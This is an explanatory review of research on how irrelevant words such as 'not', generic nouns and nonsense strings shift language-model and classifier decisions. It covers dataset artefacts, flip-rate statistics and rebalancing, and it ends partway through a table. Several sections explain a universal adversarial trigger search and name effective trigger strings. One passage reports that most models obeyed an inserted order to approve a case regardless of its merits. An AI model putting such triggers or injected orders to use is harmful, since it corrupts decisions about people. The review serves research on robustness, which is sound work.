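# How irrelevant words change language-model judgements: negation, generic nouns and unrelated text

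## What an irrelevant word is and how its effect is tested

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations increasingly use such models to make or prepare decisions about people, and words that have no bearing on a decision sometimes change it. Examples are a stray "not", a general noun such as "animal", and a string of meaningless text.

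In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to act as a loan officer and gave it two versions of one application, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation cited religion as a factor. The explanation for the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the explanation for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

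A single pair like this proves very little on its own. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the researchers drew only one answer per version, so the same application sent twice might also have produced a yes and a no. Many pairs together can show an effect. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

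### Classifiers, prompted models and natural language inference

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Adding "not" to a sentence adds a token that can affect every later calculation.

Most of the older experiments on irrelevant words use classifiers. To build one, researchers label examples with the right answers and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The finished classifier can only choose among those labels. Newer experiments mostly use prompted language models, usually without any training on the specific task. The user writes out the instructions and the case, and the model generates an answer token by token. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the top-scoring one, so identical inputs can get different answers.

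Much of the early evidence comes from one classification task, natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or could be true or false given the premise (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the example given to the people who wrote sentences for one large dataset, the Stanford corpus. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention a stick.

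Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses, three for each premise, and their shortcuts left patterns in the dataset. For instance, negating a statement is a quick way to contradict it, so negation words became common in contradictions. A pattern like this is called an artefact. It results from how people made the dataset, and it links a word to a label without the word being a reason for the label. Gururangan and colleagues measured how well these patterns predict labels by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the Stanford test set correctly, even though it never saw a premise and so could not have been doing inference. Always guessing the most common label would have got 34%.

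An artefact is a property of a dataset, and it becomes a spurious cue when a model uses it to reach an answer. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that language models learn to use such cues and that this makes them perform worse on data from other sources.

### Relevance depends on the task

An irrelevant word is a word whose presence or absence should not change the right answer to the task at hand, so whether a word is irrelevant depends on the task. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, use the case of a homeowner who wants to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right decision is to refuse. Adding a vivid account of hardship does not change that, and neither does adding a passage of the same length about a botanical garden,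 but changing the score to 700 does. The hardship story is irrelevant here because the lender's rules exclude it, though it could be the main evidence for a charity deciding who most needs help.

The word "not" can be relevant or irrelevant, depending on the sentence. In "the patient does not smoke", it reverses a fact that a doctor needs. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) made it irrelevant by adding "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis. That phrase is a tautology, a statement true in every circumstance, so adding it to a claim doesn't change whether the claim is true.

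A "not" in an ordinary sentence is also sometimes irrelevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" The contradiction comes from "angrily", so deleting "not" doesn't change the label.

Joshi and colleagues make the idea precise with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another fitting word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example without it and with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because it does not affect whether the review is positive or negative. Negation in natural language inference typically scores high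 on necessity and low on sufficiency, because readers often cannot find the label without it, but it rarely determines the label alone. Researchers have called both kinds of word "spurious", but only the director's name is irrelevant.

Irrelevant and necessary words need different tests. To check whether a model depends on an irrelevant word, such as the director's name, a tester swaps it and sees whether the output changes. Doing the same with a necessary "not" would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer. The tester instead has to keep the word and vary the text around it, so that it appears with different correct labels, but the new text brings difficulties of its own. Joshi and colleagues encountered this problem with another necessary feature, heavy overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. On high-overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, the classifier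 RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on one test set and 56.2% on another, whose sentences used grammar that was rare in the model's training data. The model's apparent dependence on overlap therefore differed greatly between the two test sets.

A model can therefore fail with negation either by changing its verdict because a tautology contains a "not" that makes no difference, or by ignoring a "not" that decides the answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, documented the second failure with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which models may still answer "Madrid". They took questions that each model had answered correctly in their plain form and added a negation. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Among recent commercial systems, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and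 Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The open models repeated the original answer more often when their confidence in it was higher. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with the word "not".

Training a model to ignore a word where it is irrelevant can easily make the model ignore it where it matters. A model trained to disregard "not" would pass the tautology test but misread the smoking history. Joshi and colleagues found something similar. When they erased necessary features from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

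### Flip rate and net shift

Suppose a model screens 100 cases, then screens them again with one irrelevant word added to each. Eight cases that passed now fail, and two that failed now pass. Each changed decision is a flip. The flip rate is the share of cases that flip, which is (8 + 2)/100, or 10%. The net shift is the flips in one direction minus the flips in the other, as a share of all cases. Here it is (8 − 2)/100, or 6 percentage points towards failing.

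Comparing only the pass rates before and after shows the 6-point difference but not that ten people got a different answer. If five of those answers had changed in each direction, the pass rate would have stayed the same.

Net shift and flip rate help to distinguish a directional effect from general instability, which people tend to confuse. A directional effect is a word's tendency to push decisions towards one answer, and it shows up as a net shift. General instability means that almost any change to the text flips some answers in both directions, which shows up in the flip rate, often with little net shift. In screening, a directional effect changes how many people get through and disadvantages those whose documents happen to contain the word. Instability makes individual outcomes arbitrary even when the totals look fine.

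Chun and Elkins give a real example of balanced flips. They added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length to cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, then compared the decisions. The decision flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, with about 88 flips towards the more favourable decision and 106 away from it. A fair coin tossed 194 times would give a split at least that uneven roughly one time in five, so the flips are not good evidence that the stories pushed decisions in either direction.

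Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found both patterns in one experiment. Models read 3,822 passages about two named people and judged whether each passage supported a stereotype-related claim about one of them, the other, or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 240 judgements changed from "neither" to naming a person, and 2 changed the other way. With GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24.

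| Change to the text | Flips each way | Pairs | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8 and 2 | 100 | 10% | 6 points |
| Emotional story instead of neutral passage, eight models (Chun and Elkins) | 88 and 106 | 6,734 | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| Typing errors, Llama-3.1-8B (Ryu and colleagues) | 240 and 2 | 3,822 | 6.3% | 6.2 points |
| Typing errors, GPT-5.4 (Ryu and colleagues) | 30 and 24 | 3,822 | 1.4% | 0.2 points |

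*The typing-error rows leave out flips from one named person to the other.*

Net shift has a trap in it, though. Imagine that 95 of 100 cases pass at first, and that any rewording whatsoever gives each case a one-in-ten chance of flipping. On average 9.5 cases will go from pass to fail and 0.5 the other way. The net shift is 9 points towards failing, and no word has pushed anything; there were simply far more passes available to lose. (Llama's result survives this objection, because it had judged only 55% of the clean passages neutral, which cannot produce a split of 240 to 2.)

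A net shift is therefore good evidence about a particular word only if it exceeds the shift that other changes to the same cases produce. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses a paraphrase control, a neutral rewording, as this baseline. The noise floor is lower still, and is the apparent change that random sampling produces when the input stays the same. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), repeated runs of unchanged triage questions differed by 1.1 points, while adding one sentence meant to sway the choice produced an average shift of 15 points.

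A low flip rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everyone never changes its decision. To test for this, Chun and Elkins also changed facts that should alter the decision, and the models responded correctly in 82% of those checks.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Counting words in a dataset can show which words occur with which labels, and so which spurious cues a model could have learned, but it can't establish whether a word is irrelevant. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that correlation with a label is neither sufficient nor necessary for a word to affect that label. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will predict a positive review, even though swapping the dish wouldn't change the verdict. Conversely, suppose four reviews are equally common, saying that the food "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing"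 or "wasn't disappointing". "Wasn't" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't correlate with either label, but removing the negation always reverses the verdict. Deciding which correlations are harmful therefore requires knowledge of the task that word counts don't provide.

Inserting a word into an input, with everything else held fixed, gives direct evidence that the insertion changes what a model does, but it is harder to tell which property of the insertion caused the change. When Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true", the accuracy of their six classifiers fell by about 23 points on average. Most of that drop probably came from the extra words, which made the hypothesis resemble the premise less, rather than from "not". Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy by about 17 points. And if the classifiers had been treating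 "not" as a sign of contradiction, their wrong answers should have moved towards "contradiction", but they moved towards "neutral".

Measurements inside a model can show whether a word affects its processing at all. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared the scores that six open models gave to a right and a wrong ending for sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models sometimes completed with "bird". Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the right ending scored higher than the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences. Evidence that a word affects a model's processing is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the word correctly. Changing the model's internal processing can also locate a fault. When the researchers stopped the later layers from drawing on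 most of the sentence, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%.

Tests on realistic decisions measure the effect where it would matter to people, so they are the most important tests for screening. Their results are specific to the models, instructions and mix of cases tested. Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories caused almost no net shift in decisions, but they limit the finding to decisions governed by explicit rules. When the added text was a direct order to approve regardless, seven of their eight models complied.

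## Word counts in training data: how negation and generic nouns came to predict labels

Eisenstein notes that the discovery that negation words strongly predict the label "contradiction" was one of the main reasons researchers became interested in spurious cues. Gururangan and colleagues were among those who made this discovery in 2018. Their classifier did not see the premises and used only the words and two-word phrases in each hypothesis. It scored 67% on the Stanford corpus and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset that takes its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35% on MultiNLI.

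### How writing to order left cues

The workers often negated the premise to write a contradiction, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" came to predict the contradiction label. "Sleeping" also predicted it, because sleeping rules out almost any other activity. So did "cat", probably because many of the photographs that the Stanford premises describe show dogs.

Replacing a specific word with a general one is a safe way to write a true statement. Workers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", and these general words came to predict entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." To write something that might be true, workers added details that the premise left open, such as "tall", "sad" or a clause beginning with "because". These additions made neutral hypotheses longer,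 and half of all Stanford hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gain, 35 points, came on the Stanford corpus. People writing hypotheses to order cannot be the only cause of these gains, because the classifier also did well on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations. It scored 87% there without the premise, compared with 65% for guessing the most common label and 81% for the best published system that used both sentences.

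How well a hypothesis alone predicts its label also seems to depend on who wrote it. In *IndoNLI*, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) had students and language-technology experts write Indonesian hypotheses, and a hypothesis-only classifier did worse on the experts' sentences. The experts were also told to cover many kinds of reasoning, which may have helped as much as their expertise. The classifier was trained only on the students' sentences, so it could have missed habits peculiar to the experts.

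Labels were easier to predict from hypotheses written by language models than from those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the Stanford instructions to three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They then trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. The resulting classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones. Many of the words that predicted labels were familiar. Mistral used "not" about 8,000 times, and 94% of those hypotheses were contradictions. GPT-4 used "outdoors" about as often, and 97% of those were entailments. GPT-4 also had its own way of contradicting a premise, writing that someone was "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses.

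According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words are not associated with contradiction in text that people write under more natural conditions than in datasets like these.

### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

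PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypotheses and three equally common labels, and one word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 99 of them contradictions. Then p(word, contradiction) is 99/300,000, p(word) is 100/300,000 and p(contradiction) is 1/3. The ratio inside the brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.333, or 2.97, so the word occurs in contradictions almost three times as often as it would by chance. The word's score is the natural logarithm of 2.97, which is 1.09. A word unrelated to the label would score 0, and the highest possible score with three equally common labels is log 3, about 1.10.

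The size of the dataset and the frequency of the word both cancel out of this calculation, so a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the maximum score of 1.10, even though one occurrence is hardly any evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating the scores. The word in the earlier example then has 199 contradictions out of 400 occurrences, and its score falls to 0.40. A word with 9,900 contradictions out of 10,000 would still score 1.07.

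Even the strongest cues cover few examples. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found the phrase "nobody is" 1,784 times in the Stanford training data, always in a contradiction, but it appears in only about 0.3% of the hypotheses. "An animal" occurred 1,185 times, 83% of them in entailments. A classifier reaches 67% accuracy by combining many such cues, most of them weaker than "nobody".

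### "Not" as a cue in arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that "not" also helped predict the correct answer in a test of whether models understand arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The incorrect one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

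A word can help someone guess only if it occurs in just one of the two warrants. Niven and Kao define a word's coverage as the share of all items that meet this condition, and its productivity as the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who chose the warrant with "not" whenever only one contained it, and tossed a coin otherwise, would be right about 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5).

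BERT did far better than that. Its best run out of 20 scored 77%, only three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, so there was no argument to understand. The best run still scored 71%. They attribute the other six points to further cues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reasons raised the best score by four points and adding the claims raised it by two. This explanation is shaky because it compares only the best runs, and the median score fell when they added either one.

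"Not" can't have been the only cue. Its productivity in the test set was 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Niven and Kao found other useful words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and their analysis of the items that were easy for BERT suggested that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

Their best evidence comes from a balanced version of the test. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated ("Google is a harmful monopoly"), which made the other warrant correct, so each warrant was right once and wrong once. A model that chooses by the wording of the warrants alone will choose the same one both times and score exactly 50%. BERT, which had trained on the original items, averaged 50% and reached 53% at best.

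### The case against every single-word correlation

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious when the task is to understand language. On this view, the problem extends beyond "not" and "nobody" to any word that predicts a label on its own.

Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent speaker knows "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and so judges a review by how its words combine. In a dataset that tests this ability, every label should therefore be equally likely whichever single word one looks at. They call tasks of this kind competency problems. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that a system that only needs to sort reviews can usefully exploit this. But a high score obtained that way reflects how often reviewers use the word, and is weak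 evidence that the system understands reviews.

They also model how human habits produce such correlations. In the model, a word starts out equally common under two labels, and a writer discards a fraction *r* of the sentences in which it goes with the less expected label. The word then goes with the expected label in 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining cases, or two thirds if the writer discards half of those sentences. Collecting more data from the same writer makes this deviation from a half easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

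To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test that, unlike PMI, takes account of how often a word occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected by chance, and n is the number of occurrences. For the word with 99 contradictions in 100 occurrences, z is (0.99 − 0.333) divided by 0.047, or about 13.9. The researchers tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs only once has a z of at most about 1.4.

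The test also detects common words that are only slightly associated with a label. If a word occurs 10,000 times and 40% of its uses are in contradictions, its PMI is only 0.18, but its z is 14.1, slightly higher than the almost perfect cue's. In the Stanford data, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which people would be unlikely to suspect.

Such slight correlations do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained classifier single words and left the rest of the input empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the classifier gave the label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the high-z words. A one-word input is very unlike a real one, as they acknowledge, so the effect within a full sentence could differ.

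One objection to the claim that all these correlations are spurious is that some giveaway words carry real knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a hypernym of "dog" (a more general term that includes it), and that a model needs examples of this to learn it. Gardner and colleagues' position is compatible with this, because the knowledge lies in the pair of words. "Animal" in a hypothesis is good evidence of entailment only if the premise mentions a dog or some other animal.

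Eisenstein objects that these correlations don't require any bias in the writers. In his simplified model of reviews, single words carry no information about the verdict only if writers negate exactly half of their statements in both positive and negative reviews. People have no reason to write this way, so almost every word in a real dataset will correlate with the label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show where this argument leads with an example training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means a positive review, it will get "not very good" wrong. By Gardner and colleagues' reasoning, pairs of words must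 then be spurious too, and so must longer phrases. But a model could learn nothing from a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that readers need default assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy, and that removing every correlation would remove those as well.

Despite these objections, the proposal still works as a standard for test sets, where the aim is to find out whether a model can do without shortcuts. It is much less useful for deciding which words a model should ignore, and it doesn't apply to a task like lending, where a word such as "bankrupt" can rightly count against an applicant.

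### Deleting, balancing and rewriting examples

Deleting the examples that give the answer away can create new artefacts. Suppose "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are neutral and 50 are entailments. Deleting the 900 contradictions leaves "no" only in neutral and entailment hypotheses, so the word now perfectly predicts that the label is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest balancing such words across labels instead. In the example, that would mean keeping 50 of the contradictions, which would still discard 85% of the hypotheses containing a word that models need to learn about. Gardner and colleagues note that filtering could remove a cue as extreme as "nobody" from the data almost entirely.

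Another approach is to edit existing examples so that the same words appear with different labels. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, this works if about half of the edits change the correct label. If every edit reverses the label, a word that the editor leaves in place comes to predict the opposite label. They found that most single-word cues disappeared from a set of yes-or-no questions in which edits typically changed the answer a little under half the time. The cues remained about as strong as before in a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the verdict.

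Balancing the data also helps less with necessary features than with irrelevant ones. Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a feature no longer predicted the label. When the feature was an irrelevant "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, a classifier trained only on examples with the mark did about equally well on examples without it. When the feature was heavy word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, a classifier trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, which require different knowledge. Negation is likely to behave the same way, because understanding "not" means learning how it combines with many other words.

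Román Jaimes's December 2025 study automates the rewriting. He listed the two-word phrases that best predicted each label. For examples containing these phrases, he had the language model GPT-5-mini change the premise slightly so that a different label became correct, while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one case the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the new premise puts the boys' trampoline inside. Two language models checked each result, and he kept only those that both approved. In the resulting test set, "nobody is" occurs equally often with two different labels.

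The classifier, ELECTRA-Small, scored 89.4% on ordinary Stanford examples after standard training. On the new test set, Román Jaimes counted a pair as correct only if the classifier labelled both the original and the rewritten version correctly. It scored 63.5%. A classifier that is given only the hypothesis always scores zero on this measure because it gives both versions the same label.

Further training on the original and rewritten pairs raised the figure to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell to 84.1%. Román Jaimes then mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples and drew a fresh sample of them for each pass through the data. The score on the pairs was again 81.0%, and accuracy on ordinary examples dropped only to 88.4%.

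So rebalancing can weaken known cues with little downside. But the same procedure produced both the training pairs and the test pairs, and both targeted phrases from the top of the same kind of list. The result is therefore weak evidence about cues that the list missed, or about larger models and other datasets. Even after the extra training, the classifier failed on about one pair in five.

### Available cues and the cues a model uses

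Word counts can't show whether a given model uses an available cue. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't show this either, because it is a different model from the one that is given both sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into two groups, labelling an example "Easy" if the premise-blind classifier had got it right and "Hard" if it had got it wrong. They then tested three of the strongest models of the time, all of which were given both sentences.

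| Model | Stanford: Easy | Stanford: Hard | MultiNLI: Easy | MultiNLI: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

*The MultiNLI figures are for the test set drawn from the same genres as the training data.*

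Every model did at least 20 points worse on the Hard examples, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The models probably did not rely on artefacts alone, because a model that used only the premise-blind classifier's cues would have got every Hard example wrong, and the models in the table got most of them right. Other causes, such as unusual wording or doubtful labels in the Hard examples, may also explain some of the gap.

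Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They took 300 Stanford examples that a simple classifier or a premise-blind one had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. A model that ignored the premise would have kept the old label and scored zero. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary Stanford data with all its artefacts, gave the new label in about 73% of cases. It did best on contradictions that had become entailments (90%) and worst on neutral examples that had become entailments (42%). The paper concludes that a strong premise-blind score is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the premise, but does not prove that it is.

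How much a model ignores the premise also varies between datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from an unrelated example, so that any answer other than "neutral" became wrong. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time, which suggests that they often relied on the hypothesis. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, responded to a similar swap at least 97% of the time, even though part of the input gave away more of the answers there than in MultiNLI.

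How often a model changes its answer after a swap can also depend on its prompt, even when the data and its word counts stay the same. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 the MultiNLI task without any worked examples, it changed its answer after 93% of the swaps. With three examples in the prompt the figure fell to 66%, and with nine it fell to 62%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

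## Inserting single words into trained classifiers

Adding a word to a classifier's input is a more direct way to find out which cues it uses. Researchers take test examples that share a correct label, put the same word in front of every hypothesis, leave the rest unchanged, and count how many answers change. A trained classifier normally gives the same label for the same text, so there is no sampling noise to subtract.

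### "Nobody" and the search for trigger words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, ran this test on three classifiers trained on the Stanford corpus. The classifiers correctly labelled 89% to 91% of entailment examples, but between 0.03% and 0.5% when "nobody" was added to the front of each hypothesis. Adding "never", "sad", "scared" or "championship" instead reduced the accuracy of all three to below 2%.

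The insertion pushed predictions towards a particular label rather than making them generally unstable. One of the classifiers called 2% of the entailment examples contradictions before the insertion and 99.4% afterwards. "Sad" and "championship" pushed the same examples towards "neutral" instead.

An automatic search found these words. It begins with an ordinary word such as "the" in front of every example and a wrong label as its target. It uses the classifier's internal calculations to estimate which replacement words would make that label more likely, then tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The search used only two of the three classifiers, but the words it found worked just as well on the third, which represented words differently.

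The search mostly found artefacts that word counts had already revealed. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the corpus, and most of the other trigger words ranked near the top for the label they pushed classifiers towards. Words taken straight from the top of the contradiction list also worked, so these classifiers did use the cues. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment examples to below 4%.

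The result for "nobody" can't be extended to every negation word. When the search targeted entailment, "not" was among the words it returned, and "not" had a higher PMI with entailment than about 96% of words.

Wallace and colleagues found similar effects in a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They excluded opinion words from the search, because putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would not test the effect of irrelevant words. The string "zoning tapping fiennes" still cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 87% to 24%.

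### Why contradictions were harder to flip

Accuracy fell much less on contradiction examples, where the five most damaging words lowered it by an average of 8 points in one classifier and by 18 and 19 points in the others. Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap explains this. Classifiers trained on this corpus tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and no single word can increase the overlap with every premise. An added word can therefore push answers away from entailment but hardly ever towards it. Consistent with this explanation, putting "joyously" in front of contradictions raised one classifier's "neutral" answers from 10% to 29% and lowered its "entailment" answers from 5% to almost none.

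Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, instead attribute the resilience of contradictions to words already in the hypotheses. In their count, the five words most closely tied to each label occurred 312 times in contradictions, 128 times in neutral hypotheses and 57 times in entailments. A contradiction therefore often contains a word such as "sleeping" that already signals its label and can offset an added "joyously". Their explanation is plausible, but they don't say how many examples the counts cover, so it is hard to tell how many contradictions such words could protect.

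Part of the asymmetry may be correct behaviour, because adding a detail to a false statement usually leaves it false, while adding one to a true statement can leave it unsupported. If the premise rules out that a man is asleep, it also rules out that he is joyously asleep. But a premise about a man playing a guitar entails that a man is playing an instrument, not that he is doing so joyously, so a classifier that switches from "entailment" to "neutral" when "joyously" is added is arguably right.

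### Whether the old label still holds

The same problem is worse for "nobody". In one of Verma and Agarwal's examples, the premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the altered hypothesis reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". This isn't grammatical English, and a person labelling it might well read it as a denial and answer "contradiction", in which case the answer key wrongly marks the classifier's answer as an error.

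Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, raised this objection and measured how much it matters. Their classifier labelled evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it, or doing neither. When they ran the same kind of search, 8 of the 18 most effective words were negations, such as "nothing" and "nobody". When they also required the search to preserve the claim's meaning, as measured by a second model, only one of the top 18 words was a negation.

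Words from the meaning-preserving search also did less damage to the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On supported claims, where the search looked for words that would make the classifier answer "refuted", the score was 0.94 with no added word, 0.06 with words from the original search, and 0.70 with words from the meaning-preserving search, a reduction in damage of about three quarters. Some of the remaining damage may also come from changed meaning, because the second model still rated the altered claims as less similar to the originals than unaltered ones.

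The objection is less convincing for a word like "tv", which doesn't negate anything, although a strict reader might answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention a television.

The tautology test of Naik and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty, because adding "and false is not true" leaves the truth of the hypothesis unchanged. They also checked whether such additions confuse people, and found that human annotators agreed with the original labels 91% of the time when the hypothesis ended with "and true is true". Naik and colleagues report no such figure for the version with "not".

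All six of their classifiers lost more accuracy with the negated phrase than with the plain one. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 10 points and averaged 6. "Not" could have contributed roughly that much at most, since the negated phrase also contains "false" and is one word longer. The extra loss is much smaller than the 89-point loss from "nobody". The classifier that scored highest on ordinary examples, at 74%, did worst on the negated phrase, at 40%. Random guessing would have scored 33%.

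However, the test covers only one negation word. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) makes this criticism and adds versions with other words typical of contradictions. Some evidence also suggests that negation misleads classifiers in ordinary sentences. Naik and colleagues read through 100 errors that the strongest classifier had made on unaltered examples, and attributed 13 to negation words that had led it to answer "contradiction". In one example, the hypothesis said that a Broadway show was "no longer enthusiastically attended", which followed from the premise that enthusiasm for it was dwindling.

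### Random words as a baseline

Since even "and true is true" does harm, a test of a particular word needs a baseline of other words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) appears to provide one, and at face value a random word does almost as much damage as an optimised one. The optimised search chose "mars" as the word for turning entailments into contradictions, and it cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to 0.1%. "Sisters", from what the paper calls a random attack, cut it to 0.6%. On neutral examples, the optimised word "cats" cut accuracy from 88% to 3%, and the "random" word for the same task, "no", cut it to 4%.

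But the researchers chose these "random" words by drawing candidates at random and then keeping those that made the classifier perform worst. The selection is obvious in the film-review results, where the "random" string for spoiling positive reviews is "pointless sooooo lifeless". The comparison therefore shows that a crude search works nearly as well as a sophisticated one, which suggests that many different words can break such a classifier. It can't show how words chosen without this selection would affect the classifier.

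Their figures also measure only lost accuracy, not which wrong answer replaced the right one. "Mars" was the optimised word both for turning entailments into contradictions and for turning neutral examples into entailments, but it is unlikely to have pushed answers in both directions.

The results for a few words that the researchers picked by hand are more informative, because they cover more than one label. "Because" raised accuracy on neutral examples from 88% to 96% and lowered it on contradictions from 80% to 70%. It seems to have pushed answers towards "neutral", the label that "because" predicted in the word counts. "Spaghetti" cut accuracy on entailments to 20% and raised it on contradictions to 90%, so it probably pushed answers towards "contradiction".

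For their baseline, Verma and Agarwal drew words from the Stanford vocabulary, spread them evenly across the three labels and did not select them by their effect. They took their optimised words from a search on an older classifier and tested both kinds on ELECTRA-Small.

| Test examples | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
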